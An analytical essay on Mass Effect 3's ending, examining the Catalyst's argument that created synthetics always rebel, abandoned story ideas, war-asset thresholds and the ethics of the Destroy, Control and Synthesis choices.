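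Neither the Leviathan nor the Catalyst considers what the harvested species might have wanted. The Leviathan values them for their tribute and the Catalyst for what it can store, so the two disagree mainly about whether the Leviathans should have been exempt from the harvest.

### The abandoned dark energy motive

BioWare once considered a motive for the Reapers that had little to do with machines. Karpyshyn described it in a 2013 interview excerpted in GameBanshee's *Drew Karpyshyn Interview, Part Two (Mass Effect Series)*. In this version, only organics could use dark energy, through the telekinetic powers that the games call biotics, and using it might damage space and time and hasten the end of the universe. The Reapers, who expected to live forever, would keep wiping out organic life to prevent this.

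The writers then considered giving the Reapers a more constructive goal. The universe might be heading for a collapse that only biotics could stop. Since the Reapers could not use biotics themselves, they would keep rebuilding galactic society in search of a species that could use them well enough. The asari and the Protheans had come close. Some of this resembles the finished story, in which the Leviathan also describes the galaxy as a long experiment.

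*Former Mass Effect Lead Writer Defends Series’ Conclusion* (Harmon, 2012) quotes a more detailed version that circulated on a web forum in March 2012, attributed to an anonymous source inside BioWare. In this version, the Reapers needed humanity's genetic diversity for a last attempt to stop the dark energy. Shepard would either let the Reapers process the human species or destroy the Reapers and trust the galaxy to find another solution in the little time left.

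This would have been a different moral problem. The Catalyst's case depends on a prediction about how created minds will behave, and peace between the quarians and the geth is evidence against it. That peace would have been irrelevant to whether a physical process was destroying the universe. Players would instead have had to decide whether a species may be sacrificed without its consent to save everyone else, and how likely the sacrifice was to work. The Reapers would have had a stronger excuse if they were right about the physics, but the story would have had much less to do with whether machines inevitably turn on their makers.

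The second game contains at least one hint of the dark energy ending. When Shepard finds Tali on Haestrom, she is studying a star that is ageing too fast because of dark energy. Shamus considers this the game's only attempt to set up the third, although he thinks the dark energy ending could have failed just as badly as the real one. According to TheGamer, Hepler confirmed that some of the lore hints at the idea but had never heard of a plan to use it.

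Karpyshyn has never described the dark energy ending as settled, though fans have often treated it as the "real" ending that BioWare threw away. He wrote on Twitter in 2012 that it was "on the table at one point" but that the original idea was about the Reapers and the relays, and in the 2013 interview he called it "just sort of an idea". Push Square's *Former BioWare Writer Discusses Alternate Ending for the Mass Effect Trilogy* (2022) reports another version, in which Shepard's side would lure the Reapers into the relays and blow up the network, cutting the galaxy's communities off from one another. Karpyshyn did not mention dark energy in that answer.

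A blog post by Karpyshyn, quoted by Dhruin on the games site RPGWatch, gives the clearest account of how much the team had decided. "Yes, we had a plan, but it was very vague," Karpyshyn wrote. He listed its few key elements, starting with the conflict between organics and synthetics. So BioWare did not invent that theme at the last minute to replace dark energy, even if the Catalyst's particular argument came late.

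## The Catalyst's claim that the created always rebel

Shepard meets the Catalyst in the last minutes of *Mass Effect 3*, where it justifies the Reapers' billion years of killing in a few sentences. It says that "the created will always rebel against their creators" and that without the Reapers, "synthetics would destroy all organics". By then, some players have made peace between the quarians and the geth, but the conversation gives Shepard no chance to mention it.

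### The argument and its two versions

The Catalyst's case has five steps. BioWare published some of them in March 2012 and added the rest in the Extended Cut that June.

| Step | The Catalyst's words | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organics build synthetics to exceed their own limits | "Organics create synthetics to improve their own existence" | Extended Cut |
| 2. Such synthetics must evolve and so surpass their makers | "They must by definition surpass their creators" | Extended Cut |
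| 3. Surpassing brings conflict | "The created will always rebel against their creators" | Original |
| | "The result is conflict, destruction, chaos" | Extended Cut |
| 4. Unchecked, the conflict ends all organic life | "Without us to stop it, synthetics would destroy all organics" | Original |
| 5. The harvest prevents this at a lower cost | "We've created the cycle so that never happens" | Original |

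Engadget's *Documenting the changes in Mass Effect 3's Extended Cut DLC* (2012) lists three topics the longer version added to the conversation: what the Catalyst is, what the Reapers are for, and the Crucible. The added lines in the table all come from the Reaper topic. Players can skip that topic, so someone can still finish the game having heard only the March argument.

The March version of the ending already contained the core of the argument. On 6 June 2012, before the Extended Cut came out, game researcher Jesper Juul's *Really liked the Mass Effect 3 Ending* (2012) summarized the Reapers' goal as preventing organic life from creating synthetics advanced enough to destroy it. But the March version did not explain why synthetics would want to destroy organic life. The *Leviathan* expansion added a few more lines that August. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3 Leviathan DLC to add new ending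 dialogue* reported that players had already found lines for the expansion in the Extended Cut's files, so BioWare seems to have prepared the two revisions together.

The Catalyst never says outright that the harvest does less harm than the disaster it prevents, but its defence depends on this, because a harvest that did as much harm would solve nothing.

### Why organics would build machines they cannot match

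The Catalyst's account of why organics build synthetics fits the quarians fairly well, since they kept improving the geth to do harder jobs. But the Catalyst also says that makers who want more must let their machines evolve, and most people in the setting don't. They buy VIs, which cannot learn, and the Council licenses or punishes the few who try to build anything smarter. The claim is much more plausible if it only means somebody in each civilization will eventually ignore the rules, as Cerberus did.

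The Catalyst's claim that evolving synthetics surpass their creators "by definition" is weaker. Nearly every tool surpasses its maker in some way, since people build cranes to lift more than they can. A geth could be stronger than any quarian and still be harmless. The Catalyst's argument requires machines that surpass their makers in general intelligence and power, which is a prediction about engineering and can't be true by definition.

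The Catalyst also assumes that the organic creators won't change. Yet it points out that Shepard is already partly synthetic, and after the truce on Rannoch some quarians let geth programs into their suits to strengthen their immune systems. If organics can improve themselves with synthetic technology, machines might never get very far ahead of them.

### Whether surpassing leads to conflict

In the original March 2012 release, the Catalyst said that the created "rebel", which implies that the machines are to blame. In the Extended Cut, it speaks instead of "conflict", which either side could start. The change matters because the geth are a good example of conflict but not of rebellion.

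Shamus Young (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, argues that the geth and EDI both contradict the Catalyst's claim. He writes that the quarians were always the aggressors and that the geth were always willing to make peace. He overstates this when he suggests that the geth may be the least warlike people in the galaxy, since they killed billions of quarians and let no visitor leave their space for nearly three centuries. But the geth did not start the war, so they are a bad example of creations that turn on their creators.

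The geth fit the later wording better. The quarian government attacked because it feared what its machines were becoming. Makers who are surpassed by their machines, or expect to be, may strike first, so war can follow even if the machines are peaceful. Showing that the quarians were to blame therefore does not refute this version of the claim.

The truce between the geth and the quarians is stronger evidence against the Catalyst's claim. When Legion uploads the Reaper code, the geth become more intelligent and more dangerous than they have ever been without a Reaper controlling them. If superior ability were enough to cause a war, the geth should be most hostile then. They make peace if the quarians stop firing, and destroy the fleet if it keeps attacking. Their ability is the same in both cases, so something else must explain the different outcomes. A player essay on Giant Bomb, *Synthetics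 vs. Organics, the Catalyst, and Endings (Spoilers)*, concludes that how synthetics react depends largely on how their organic creators behave.

Cerberus built EDI partly from a program that Shepard once fought on the Moon, so her history is less peaceful than it first seems. But as EDI she never turns on the crew, even when everyone aboard the *Normandy* is at her mercy. Her break with Cerberus technically satisfies the March rule without endangering organic life in general.

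"Why the Catalyst Was Right", an essay on the blog AmbiGaming Corner, defends the Catalyst as an exercise in arguing the other side. Its author, Athena, cites stories in which creations overthrow those who made or ruled them, such as the Olympian gods defeating the Titans and the creature in *Frankenstein* destroying its maker's family. These stories show that the fear is old, but they are not evidence of how machines behave. Athena then concedes that synthetics will work with organics who respect them, and proposes instead that the oppressed always rebel against their oppressors. In the comments, Athena rejects the Catalyst's claim that the created must destroy their creators.

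Oppression explains the games' conflicts better than being created does. The geth were property, and EDI broke with the group that had shackled her. But nobody was oppressing the heretics when they joined Sovereign to get a better body. Treating created minds well would therefore prevent some conflicts in the series, but probably not all.

### Why organic life outlived the first machine wars

Organic life as a whole might survive even if every civilization fought a war with its machines. The Leviathans ruled the galaxy, and by their account one species after another built machines that destroyed it. "We could not protect them from themselves," one says in *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*. There were no Reapers yet to limit the damage, but when the first harvest began, the Leviathans were alive, and so was enough other organic life for the intelligence to have gathered data on it across the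 galaxy. For some reason, the machines that destroyed their makers had not wiped out the rest of organic life.

The fan site Mass Effect Indoctrination (2012) makes the same distinction, noting that machines that destroyed their makers did not necessarily want to wipe out all organic life. One of Athena's readers adds that nobody, not even the Reapers, can confirm that machines would do so, because it has never happened.

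A defender of the Catalyst could reply that the wars before the first harvest were not really "unchecked" because the Leviathans were holding the machines back. A species that controlled the galaxy might well have been able to destroy a machine army that had killed its makers. But the Leviathan never mentions fighting any machines. If its people did contain them, they did so without harvesting anyone, which suggests that a less destructive solution was possible.

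The survival of organic life is also weaker evidence against the Catalyst's claim than it first appears. If machines had wiped out all organic life a billion years ago, no organic would be around to discuss it, so anyone who asks whether machines will destroy organic life must live in a galaxy where they have not yet done so. This helps the Catalyst only a little, because it provides no evidence for the claim.

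The Catalyst's claim also assumes that machines would have a motive to kill organics who never harmed them, but the geth stopped chasing the quarian fleet when it no longer seemed a threat. Tristan Gillis, a reader of Young's essay, suggests that a sufficiently malicious machine might kill even primitive life to keep its dominance forever. Another reader, Mistwraithe, thinks that some short-sighted group will eventually build a violent AI and let it mine resources and manufacture more machines. Mistwraithe's argument is better than the Catalyst's because it requires only one violent AI that nobody could stop, rather than hostility from machines in general.

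Mistwraithe also says the games should have shown an AI that destroyed a civilization and failed to take the galaxy only because others were strong enough to stop it. The closest example is the Metacon War, but Javik says the Protheans were beginning to win it.

### What the Catalyst can know

The Catalyst has far more experience of civilizations than anyone else in the story. One harvest every 50,000 years for a billion years would make 20,000 harvests, though the number is probably lower because the Reapers built the relays to shorten the time between harvests. It would be reasonable to trust the Catalyst over a human who has watched one truce for a few months.

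Each harvest stops a civilization before anyone can see what its machines would have done. Statisticians call such data censored. If a doctor killed every patient at forty, the records could not show how many would have died of heart disease at sixty. The Catalyst may know how often civilizations build thinking machines and how often fighting breaks out, but it cannot have learned from the harvests how those wars would have ended. The Reapers interrupted the Metacon War, for instance, so the Catalyst never found out whether the Protheans would have won.

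The Catalyst's best evidence comes from before the harvests. In the Extended Cut, it says that its makers first told it to oversee relations between synthetic and organic life and "to establish a connection", but that its efforts "always ended in conflict". It does not say how often it tried, how long each attempt lasted or who broke the peace. The organics involved were also living under the Leviathans' control. After *Leviathan*, the Catalyst itself blames its makers for part of the problem. If it is right, the failures it reports are weak evidence about a galaxy that the Leviathans no longer rule.

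Later evidence has a different flaw, because the Reapers helped cause some of the conflicts. Sovereign recruited the heretics, and the Reapers seized control of the zha'til, so these conflicts can hardly prove that the created naturally rebel. Young calls the Reapers "the only apparent cause" of the problem they want to solve, but this goes too far, since the quarians and geth fought the Morning War without any help from the Reapers.

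The Catalyst is itself a creation that killed its makers, so it looks like the best example of its own rule. Mass Effect Indoctrination describes it as "a creation rebelling against its creator", but the Catalyst disagrees. If Shepard has met the Leviathans and says they feel betrayed, it answers, "We did as we were expected," and claims to be carrying out their request.

The Catalyst's own history undermines its claim, whether or not it rebelled against its creators. If it rebelled, it is one of the beings it warns about, and organics have no more reason to trust it than any other machine. If it obeyed, the deadliest machine in the galaxy's history never rebelled, and stopping rebellions would not have prevented the harvest.

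The Reapers are another possible counterexample. The Catalyst compares its creations to a fire that does what its nature requires, which implies that they have obeyed it for a billion years. This obedience contradicts the Catalyst's claim that the created always rebel, unless it has some reply. It could say, for example, that the Reapers are not separate beings because it embodies their collective intelligence.

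### "Always" as a claim about the long run

The Catalyst's claim is much harder to refute if "always" means "sooner or later". On this reading, many created minds may live peacefully and some conflicts may end in a truce. But organic life has to survive every new machine that anyone builds, and a small risk can become a near certainty if it continues for long enough.

Suppose that in each century there is a 1% chance that machines destroy all organic life. The chance of surviving one century is 99%, or 0.99. To survive two centuries, organic life has to survive both, so the chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Over 500 centuries, the length of one cycle, the calculation is:

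0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

At this rate, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 centuries. The 1% rate is only an illustration, since the Catalyst never gives a figure.

The result depends heavily on the risk staying the same. If it starts at 1% and halves each century, the chance of survival is:

0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × 0.99875 × … ≈ 0.98, or about 98%.

Most of the danger then comes in the first few centuries. The risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, however long the civilization lasts.

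The risk could also keep falling, but too slowly to make organic life permanently safe. For example, it could be 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on.

| Centuries | Risk stays at 1% | Risk is 1% divided by the number of the century | Risk halves each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% survive | 97.1% survive | 98.0% survive |
| 100 | 36.6% survive | 94.9% survive | 98.0% survive |
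| 500 | 0.7% survive | 93.4% survive | 98.0% survive |

In the middle case, extinction is eventually certain because the risks add up without limit, but organic life still has a 93% chance of surviving a whole cycle. So "It is inevitable" could be true and still be a bad reason for a harvest every 50,000 years. The Catalyst needs the stronger assumption that the risk stays high enough to make disaster likely within a single cycle.

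The idea that the risk is constant has some merit, because new species keep reaching the stars and each could repeat the quarians' mistakes. The truce on Rannoch binds only the quarians and the geth. In a line from the original release, the Catalyst similarly warns Shepard that destroying the Reapers would bring only a temporary peace: "Soon, your children will create synthetics, and then the chaos will come back."

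The recent peace on Rannoch also proves little. If the risk of disaster were a constant 1% per century, about 99.99% of years would pass without one, so anyone who believes in that risk would expect a few peaceful months. Even the three centuries since the Morning War are far too short to settle the matter, because the chance of getting through them without a disaster would be 97%.

On the other hand, the risk could fall as organics and synthetics learn to live together. The quarians have seen what happened when they attacked the geth. Friendly synthetics would also help defend organics against hostile ones, as EDI and the geth do against the Reapers.

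The harvest prevents most of this learning. It kills the people who have gained the experience and leaves their successors to start again with little more than ruins. If the first centuries with thinking machines are the most dangerous, the Reapers make the galaxy repeat them. One century at 1% risk in each cycle would reduce the chance of survival to the same 0.7% after 500 cycles, unless the Reapers always arrived in time to stop the disaster. In the current cycle, they invaded only after the geth had been independent for nearly 300 years.

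The long-run defence keeps the Catalyst's warning about extinction but gives up its claim that the created *always* rebel. A 1% risk of extinction per century is compatible with nearly all created minds being peaceful, and the Catalyst would then have no grounds for assuming that any particular civilization's machines are about to destroy it.

### Whether the harvest costs less

If machines had a constant 1% chance per century of destroying organic life, it would last an average of 100 centuries, much less than one cycle. The harvest leaves the younger species alive, so over a billion years it might allow far more people to live than would without it. Henson, another reader of Young's essay, sees some logic in killing one set of civilizations if they would otherwise end all life forever. This is a serious argument, but the Catalyst still has to explain why it may sacrifice people who have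 not consented.

If the risk falls by half each century, the harvest makes no sense even on its own terms, because the Reapers destroy every advanced civilization in every cycle to avoid a total risk of about 2%.

The harvest also closely resembles the disaster it is meant to prevent, since a fleet of machines destroys organic civilizations. In the Extended Cut, Shepard can object that the galaxy is already at war with the Reapers. The Catalyst replies that the Reapers are no more interested in war than a fire is when it burns. Whether the Reapers think of it as a war makes no difference to the people they kill, and unlike a fire, the Catalyst can consider alternatives. It has just said that it tried other methods before choosing the harvest.

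The remaining differences are that the Reapers spare the younger species and store something of the older ones. The Collectors and the husks make the value of that storage very doubtful. The Extended Cut makes the Reapers' purpose even less clear, because the Catalyst now says that they also preserve synthetic life and allow new organic and synthetic life to flourish, which is an odd goal if synthetics are the danger.

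The Reapers could also have intervened much less. They are strong enough to fight every government in the galaxy at once, so they could presumably have waited until a machine civilization attacked organic life in general, and then destroyed the attackers. The Catalyst might answer that by then the machines could be too strong even for the Reapers. That is possible, but the Reapers control the relays everyone depends on and have had a billion years to prepare.

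The Crucible makes it harder to believe that there were no alternatives. The Catalyst says the device can destroy all synthetics in the galaxy and that, if it is intact, organics should have little trouble repairing the damage. Using it on peaceful geth would be terrible, but it could stop a machine army about to exterminate organic life. The Catalyst noticed the design several cycles ago and thought it had been eradicated. So the Reapers appear to have tried to suppress a weapon that could save organics from machines, which is the Reapers' own task.

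### The charge that the ending contradicts the geth story

Besides faulting the Catalyst's logic, many critics blamed BioWare for contradicting its own story. In an essay written before the Extended Cut and republished by Kotaku Australia, Sparky Clarkson argued that the games refute "at every turn" the idea that AI and organics must go to war, only for the finale to present that war as inevitable. Clarkson admits that the games blur this message by making Shepard shoot so many synthetics, but in dialogue and plot the machines are mostly neutral or friendly.

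A critic on Game Developer, also writing before the revision, refused to destroy the geth because they had just become individuals and were helping the quarians. The critic thought BioWare could have been consistent either by making peace on Rannoch impossible or by writing an ending in which organics and synthetics live side by side as they are.

Young had considered the reply that the geth are an exception and that machine genocide will come sooner or later. He answered that such an ending requires players to ignore what they have seen, when the end of a story should fulfil everything before it. The long-run calculation does not answer this objection to the storytelling. A prediction about the next 50,000 years may be correct, but the story has to give players some reason to believe it if they are to take it seriously. The games could have done so by showing an earlier peace that failed.

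Input's *'Mass Effect 3' works better as propaganda than an RPG* points out that the contradiction depends on the player's history, because peace on Rannoch is impossible in a game started without earlier saves. The essay, which is hostile to the game, argues that this version tells a more coherent story, since every act suggests that different peoples cannot live together. Players who import the right choices undermine that message by finding peaceful solutions. This explains well why some players found the Catalyst more convincing than others, but it is a weak defence of BioWare, which built the trilogy around choices that carry over. Even without an imported save, the game doesn't fully support the Catalyst's claim, because EDI is still friendly.

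CBR defends part of the Catalyst's case. It argues that the series is full of organics who doom themselves, such as the salarians, who gave the krogan advanced technology, suffered the krogan rebellions and are now considering giving it to the even more violent yahg. Immortal machines might see such people as children playing with fire. According to CBR, the mistake was to describe the danger as a conflict between organics and synthetics, which Shepard's experience can contradict. The truce on Rannoch would not refute a warning about reckless civilizations, because the krogan are organic and the quarians' own recklessness began the Morning War, but that warning would no longer be a claim about created minds.

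The mismatch between the Rannoch missions and the ending may partly reflect how BioWare made the game. PC Gamer's *One early idea for Mass Effect 3's ending involved a reaper god* quotes the gameplay designer Manveer Heir as saying that the ending "came in really late". John Ebenger, the cinematic designer, recalls that many of the team could not see what it would be. An earlier version had no Catalyst. Some of the developers who made the Rannoch missions may therefore not have known that the ending would contradict their work.

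The Catalyst may also be wrong. A character's opinion is not necessarily the author's, and Mass Effect Indoctrination concludes that the Catalyst is either mistaken or lying to influence Shepard. Athena jokes that it may be a VI that wrongly believes it is an AI. Nothing in the conversation rules this out. But stories usually signal when a speaker is unreliable, for example by having another character object, and Shepard is the only other character present.

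### Why it matters that Shepard cannot cite the peace

Shepard argues with the Catalyst, but badly. In one reply, Shepard says that without hope, organics "might as well be machines, programmed to do as we are told". A Shepard who has heard Legion ask about its soul and watched EDI rewrite her own priorities should know that this describes machines poorly. The reply also fails to answer the Catalyst, which claims that machines don't do as they are told.

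On TV Tropes, fans ask why Shepard says nothing about the geth, and one answers that there is little point in arguing during a battle. Shepard is badly hurt and people are dying outside. But in the Extended Cut, Shepard can ask about the Catalyst's origins and who designed the Crucible, and one sentence about Rannoch would have been more useful than either question.

BioWare could have written a reply about the geth that only some players heard. The Catalyst already describes the Crucible's effects differently depending on how badly the Crucible is damaged, and it recognizes players who have completed *Leviathan*. The reply would have required one more condition of this kind.

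In March 2012, a player called iproxtaco wrote in *Mass Effect 3 Ending Discussion* (2012), a forum thread started by Aldarionn, that the scene might have been acceptable if the Catalyst had simply replied that it had seen peace between organics and synthetics before and that "it never lasts". That reply would have based the Catalyst's claim on past cases, and Shepard could then have asked how those earlier periods of peace ended and whether the Reapers had anything to do with it. Kotaku (2024) defends the original ending but concedes that it lacked satisfactory ways to question the Catalyst's views.

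The silence also affects what Shepard can do. The Catalyst controls the Reapers, so if Shepard could change its mind, it might call off the harvest without anyone firing the Crucible. One of Athena's readers imagined an ending in which the Catalyst acknowledges the peace that Shepard has made and stops the killing. This is plausible, because the Catalyst does give up the harvest as a permanent answer. It says that Shepard is the first organic to reach the room where they meet on the Citadel, and that this proves its solution will no longer work. But it never has to consider whether the truce between the quarians and the geth might be a reason to give up the theory behind the harvest.

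## The four endings: Destroy, Control, Synthesis and refusal

The Catalyst has given up the harvest and asks Shepard to choose another way to end the conflict between organic and synthetic life. Shepard can destroy all synthetics, take control of the Reapers, or merge organic and synthetic life. Since the Extended Cut, Shepard can also refuse all three. Chris Hepler, who wrote EDI in the third game, told TheGamer that none of the three options is "perfectly moral" or the right answer for everyone.

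### What the Crucible does

Shepard's allies build the Crucible to wipe out the Reapers, but they do not know how it works. In *Mass Effect 3*, Liara T'Soni, the asari archaeologist who finds the plans on Mars, says it is far too dangerous to use until they understand it. Admiral Hackett, who commands the human fleets, admits that it "scares the hell out of me". He compares it to the atomic bomb, which some scientists feared might ignite Earth's atmosphere.

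Vendetta, a Prothean VI, tells Shepard that no earlier cycle has beaten the Reapers with the Crucible, although each one improved the design. At some point somebody adapted the plans to include the Citadel, presumably because the Crucible was too weak alone. The Catalyst describes the Crucible as "little more than a power source" whose energy spreads across the galaxy through the Citadel and the relays. This helps explain how one machine can have three such different effects, since Shepard's actions on the Citadel apparently determine how the energy is used.

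The Catalyst also says that the Crucible has changed it and created new possibilities, but that it cannot carry them out itself. It does not explain why. Shepard's allies had planned only to destroy the Reapers, so everything Shepard knows about the other two options comes from the Catalyst, the Reapers' leader, a few minutes before the choice.

### How the strength score limits the choice

Players collect war assets, such as fleets and scientists, each of which adds points to a total. In the 2012 versions, the game multiplies this total by a percentage called readiness to get Effective Military Strength. At 50% readiness, a total of 5,000 becomes 2,500. Players could raise their readiness by playing multiplayer. The 2021 remaster drops readiness and uses the total itself. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* gives the thresholds for each version.

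| What the player gets | Original, March 2012 | Extended Cut, June 2012 | *Legendary Edition*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one option, Destroy or Control | Up to 1,750 | Up to 1,599 | Up to 3,199 |
| Both, with heavy damage | Up to 2,350 | 1,600 to 2,349 | 3,200 to 4,199 |
| Both, one of them much less damaging | 2,350 to 2,650 | 2,350 to 2,649 | 4,200 to 5,199 |
| Both, with little damage | 2,650 to 2,800 | 2,650 to 2,799 | 5,200 to 6,199 |
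| Synthesis as well | Over 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| A chance that Shepard survives Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

When only one option appears, which one depends on whether Shepard destroyed the Collectors' base or handed it to Cerberus at the end of the second game. According to Fextralife, players who destroyed the base get Destroy and those who saved it get Control. In the original release of *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst does not mention Synthesis to a player with fewer than 2,800 points.

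RPG Site thinks the remaster takes about as much effort as the Extended Cut, but BioWare warned on the PlayStation Blog that full preparation would be harder, and the thresholds support BioWare. At 50% readiness, an Extended Cut player needed a total of 5,600 for Synthesis and 6,200 for Shepard's survival. The remaster requires 6,200 and 7,400. Extended Cut players could also make their targets easier to reach by raising readiness.

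In the story, a low score means that the Crucible reaches the Citadel in bad condition. The Catalyst then warns that "Few organics will survive the blast." With a middling score, it says that the blast will harm many people who need synthetic technology to live, which threatens the quarians in their sealed suits.

In the journal *Game Studies*, Jordan Youngblood argues that players learn from numbers like these to ask which communities are worth the effort of keeping alive. The score rewards peace on Rannoch because both fleets then join the war, but it also counts the geth as points towards firing a weapon that may kill them.

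### Destroy

In the Destroy ending, the Crucible's blast kills the Reapers and every other synthetic, including EDI and any geth who survived Rannoch. The Catalyst says the device "will not discriminate" and points out that Shepard is partly synthetic too. Shepard usually dies, but with a high enough score, the last shot shows an armoured body taking a breath in the rubble.

Which allies Shepard kills by choosing Destroy depends on what happened on Rannoch. If the quarians wiped out the geth, EDI is the only synthetic ally who dies. If the geth wiped out the quarians, Destroy leaves neither people alive. If the two sides made a truce, Destroy exterminates the geth just after they have become individuals and joined the war on Shepard's side.

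The geth's deaths in the Destroy ending are collateral damage, meaning harm that an attacker foresees but does not want, since the blast would stop the Reapers just as well if every geth survived it. Katherine Cross, in Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, quotes her partner's name for the finale, "choose-your-colour genocide". Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, which Shepard need not have. The lack of intent does not make the act permissible, because even ethicists who accept collateral damage usually require a sufficiently important goal and no less harmful way of reaching it.

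Stopping the Reapers is clearly important enough to justify serious harm. Whether Shepard has a less harmful way to do it depends on the strength score. If the only choices are Destroy and refusal, the geth die either way, because the Reapers will kill them if Shepard refuses. With a higher score, Shepard can take control of the Reapers and the geth will live. A Shepard who still chooses Destroy is sacrificing an allied people to avoid the dangers of Control, which is too serious to call "collateral damage."

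Nobody asks the geth whether they consent to Destroy. Their crews accepted the risk of dying in battle, but that is different from agreeing to be exterminated by their own side. EDI has at least said that she would risk ceasing to function for Joker, so she might agree if Shepard could ask her.

The main argument for Destroy is that Shepard has to take little on trust. The fleets came to Earth to kill the Reapers, and this option does so. Control and Synthesis depend on an enemy's promises about what will happen once Shepard is dead. Destroy also leaves nobody ruling the galaxy and does not redesign anyone's body.

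In Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices*, John Perich makes a broader argument in defence of the original release, in which every ending destroys the relays and cuts the galaxy's peoples off from one another. He argues that no safe, conventional choice could have ended the harvest, because the relays were the bait in the Reapers' trap. He compares Shepard to a leader in Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion* who destroys a network of teleportation gates, killing millions so that trillions may survive. This is a good defence of destroying the relays, but it does not cover the geth, who were never part of the trap. The loss of the relays also matters less now, because Fextralife's *Extended Cut* describes them as repairable at higher scores.

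Destroy may not solve the problem of AI and organics, as Hepler admits. The Catalyst's warning that the survivors' children will build new synthetics is almost certainly right, since the Council's laws against AI never stopped Cerberus. It is less certain that the new machines will fight their makers, but Destroy could make that more likely. It kills the synthetics who had learned to live with organics, and their successors will find out that organics once saved themselves by exterminating an ally. They would have good reason to strike before anyone could build another Crucible.

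### Control

If Shepard chooses Control, the Crucible dissolves the commander's body, and an intelligence with Shepard's thoughts and memories replaces the Catalyst. "I do not look forward to being replaced by you," the Catalyst says, though it would have to accept the change. The Reapers stop fighting and repair the relays. EDI and the geth survive.

Until this point, the game has treated controlling the Reapers as a delusion. The main advocate of control is the Illusive Man, the leader of Cerberus, who tells Shepard on Mars that he wants to "dominate and harness the Reapers' power" for humanity. He says his horribly altered soldiers are "being improved". Later he tells the Reapers what the Crucible is for, and they move the Citadel to Earth to guard it. Blizzard Watch (2022) says his obsession almost certainly came from indoctrination, and describes him as barely recognizable as human by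 the end, with Reaper technology spreading across his face. Just before meeting the Catalyst, a persuasive Shepard can convince him that the Reapers control him, and he kills himself.

According to Vendetta, a similar splinter group among the Protheans wanted to dominate the Reapers instead of destroying them, and this division helped keep the Protheans from using the Crucible. The other Protheans later discovered that the group was indoctrinated.

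Playing at Leadership's *That ME3 Post* (2012), an essay on a University of Richmond blog, criticizes the game for presenting control as both impossible and evil and then offering it with little explanation. The Catalyst does address the impossibility, saying that the Illusive Man was right but "could never have taken control...because we already controlled him." Control may well be possible if Shepard is free of indoctrination, though that doesn't settle whether it is evil. The two earlier cases should also worry any Shepard drawn to control, because in both, the wish to master the Reapers served them.

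The Illusive Man wants human supremacy, while Shepard may want only to end the war, but Control would give either of them the same power. No one could vote out, arrest or defeat the ruler of the Reapers, whereas even a Spectre has to answer to the Council. The Catalyst also began with good intentions, as "the Catalyst for peace between organics and synthetics", but its makers could not stop it.

Shepard's character is therefore the main safeguard, and it may not last. In this setting, the same AI files produce a different personality in new hardware. The Catalyst says Shepard will lose all connection to humanity, which presumably includes the friends who used to argue with the commander. Even a small constant risk that Shepard becomes a tyrant would also add up over a whole cycle, just as a small risk of machine wars would.

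Shepard narrates the epilogue of the Control ending. Gamer Guides' *Destroy or Control the Crucible* lists separate versions for Paragon, Renegade and neutral commanders, so the galaxy's future depends on Shepard's temperament. Siliconera's reviewer called the narration "one of the creepiest things I have ever heard".

Critics disagree about whether Control is unfair to the Reapers or too kind to them. Cross describes it as a form of enslavement, as does Input's *Mass Effect 3 works better as propaganda than RPG*. That description is reasonable if the Reapers have wills of their own, although the Catalyst already commanded them and Shepard would only be a new master. Hepler objects instead that Control rewards the Reapers, and they do escape punishment for a billion years of killing.

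Control has the advantage of sparing every ally except Shepard, and it can be temporary. The Catalyst promises that the Reapers will be Shepard's to direct "as you see fit", so Shepard could have them repair the relays and then fly into a star. This would end the threat without killing any geth. However, Shepard might keep finding reasons to delay giving up such power. The game never shows Shepard destroying the Reapers this way, and in the Extended Cut they stay on to carry out Shepard's will.

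Control could also deal with the Catalyst's problem better than the harvest did. Shepard could leave organics and synthetics alone unless one side was about to exterminate the other. But organic life would then depend on a machine that no one could resist if it went wrong.

### Synthesis

The Catalyst calls Synthesis "the ideal solution". Shepard jumps into the Crucible's beam, which breaks down Shepard's body and spreads its energy through the galaxy. All organic and synthetic life then combines into what the Catalyst calls a new kind of DNA. Organics integrate fully with synthetic technology, and synthetics gain an understanding of organics. The Reapers help rebuild, and EDI narrates the epilogue.

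*That ME3 Post* objects that this makes no biological or physical sense, since even leaves end up with circuits on them. Hepler does not dispute that, and says the project's leaders embraced "space magic" from the beginning. Even if a player accepts the magic, the moral difficulties remain.

Only Shepard agrees to the change. Hepler says Synthesis "basically violates the entire galaxy's bodily autonomy without consent". Cross would enjoy becoming a cyborg herself, but imagines billions of people objecting for personal, moral or spiritual reasons. Their approval afterwards would prove little, because Synthesis might have changed their values, as rewriting would have changed those of the heretics.

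The Catalyst seems to admit that consent matters. In *Mass Effect 3*, it says that it once tried something similar to Synthesis and failed because organics were not ready. "It is not something that can be...forced," it tells Shepard, then adds, "You are ready. And you may choose it." The word "you" can mean Shepard or all organics, and the Catalyst's argument depends on both meanings. Shepard can agree to die, but a child on a distant colony who has never heard of the plan cannot agree to it.

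Synthesis works even though almost no one has agreed to it, so the Catalyst cannot mean that it requires willing subjects. Perhaps it means that an organic has to start the reaction, or that civilizations must first rely heavily on technology. The Catalyst hints at the second reading when it tells Shepard that synthetics are already part of organic life and asks whether Shepard can imagine living without them. But accepting a medical implant does not mean agreeing to every later alteration.

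The Catalyst also says Synthesis is now inevitable, which is a reason not to impose it. People could adopt the technology gradually, as some quarians already do after the truce, and anyone who disliked it could decline. Shepard would still have to stop the Reapers some other way first.

BioWare's plan for a sequel apparently included this gradual route. Kenneth Shepard's 2026 Kotaku report on the cancelled game, *New Mass Effect 5 Leak Explains How It Was Going To Deal*, describes a setting 600 years after the war. Cybernetics would have become more common whichever ending the player had chosen, but sooner with Synthesis. Kotaku could not verify the leaker's role, but a separate source said the details were accurate.

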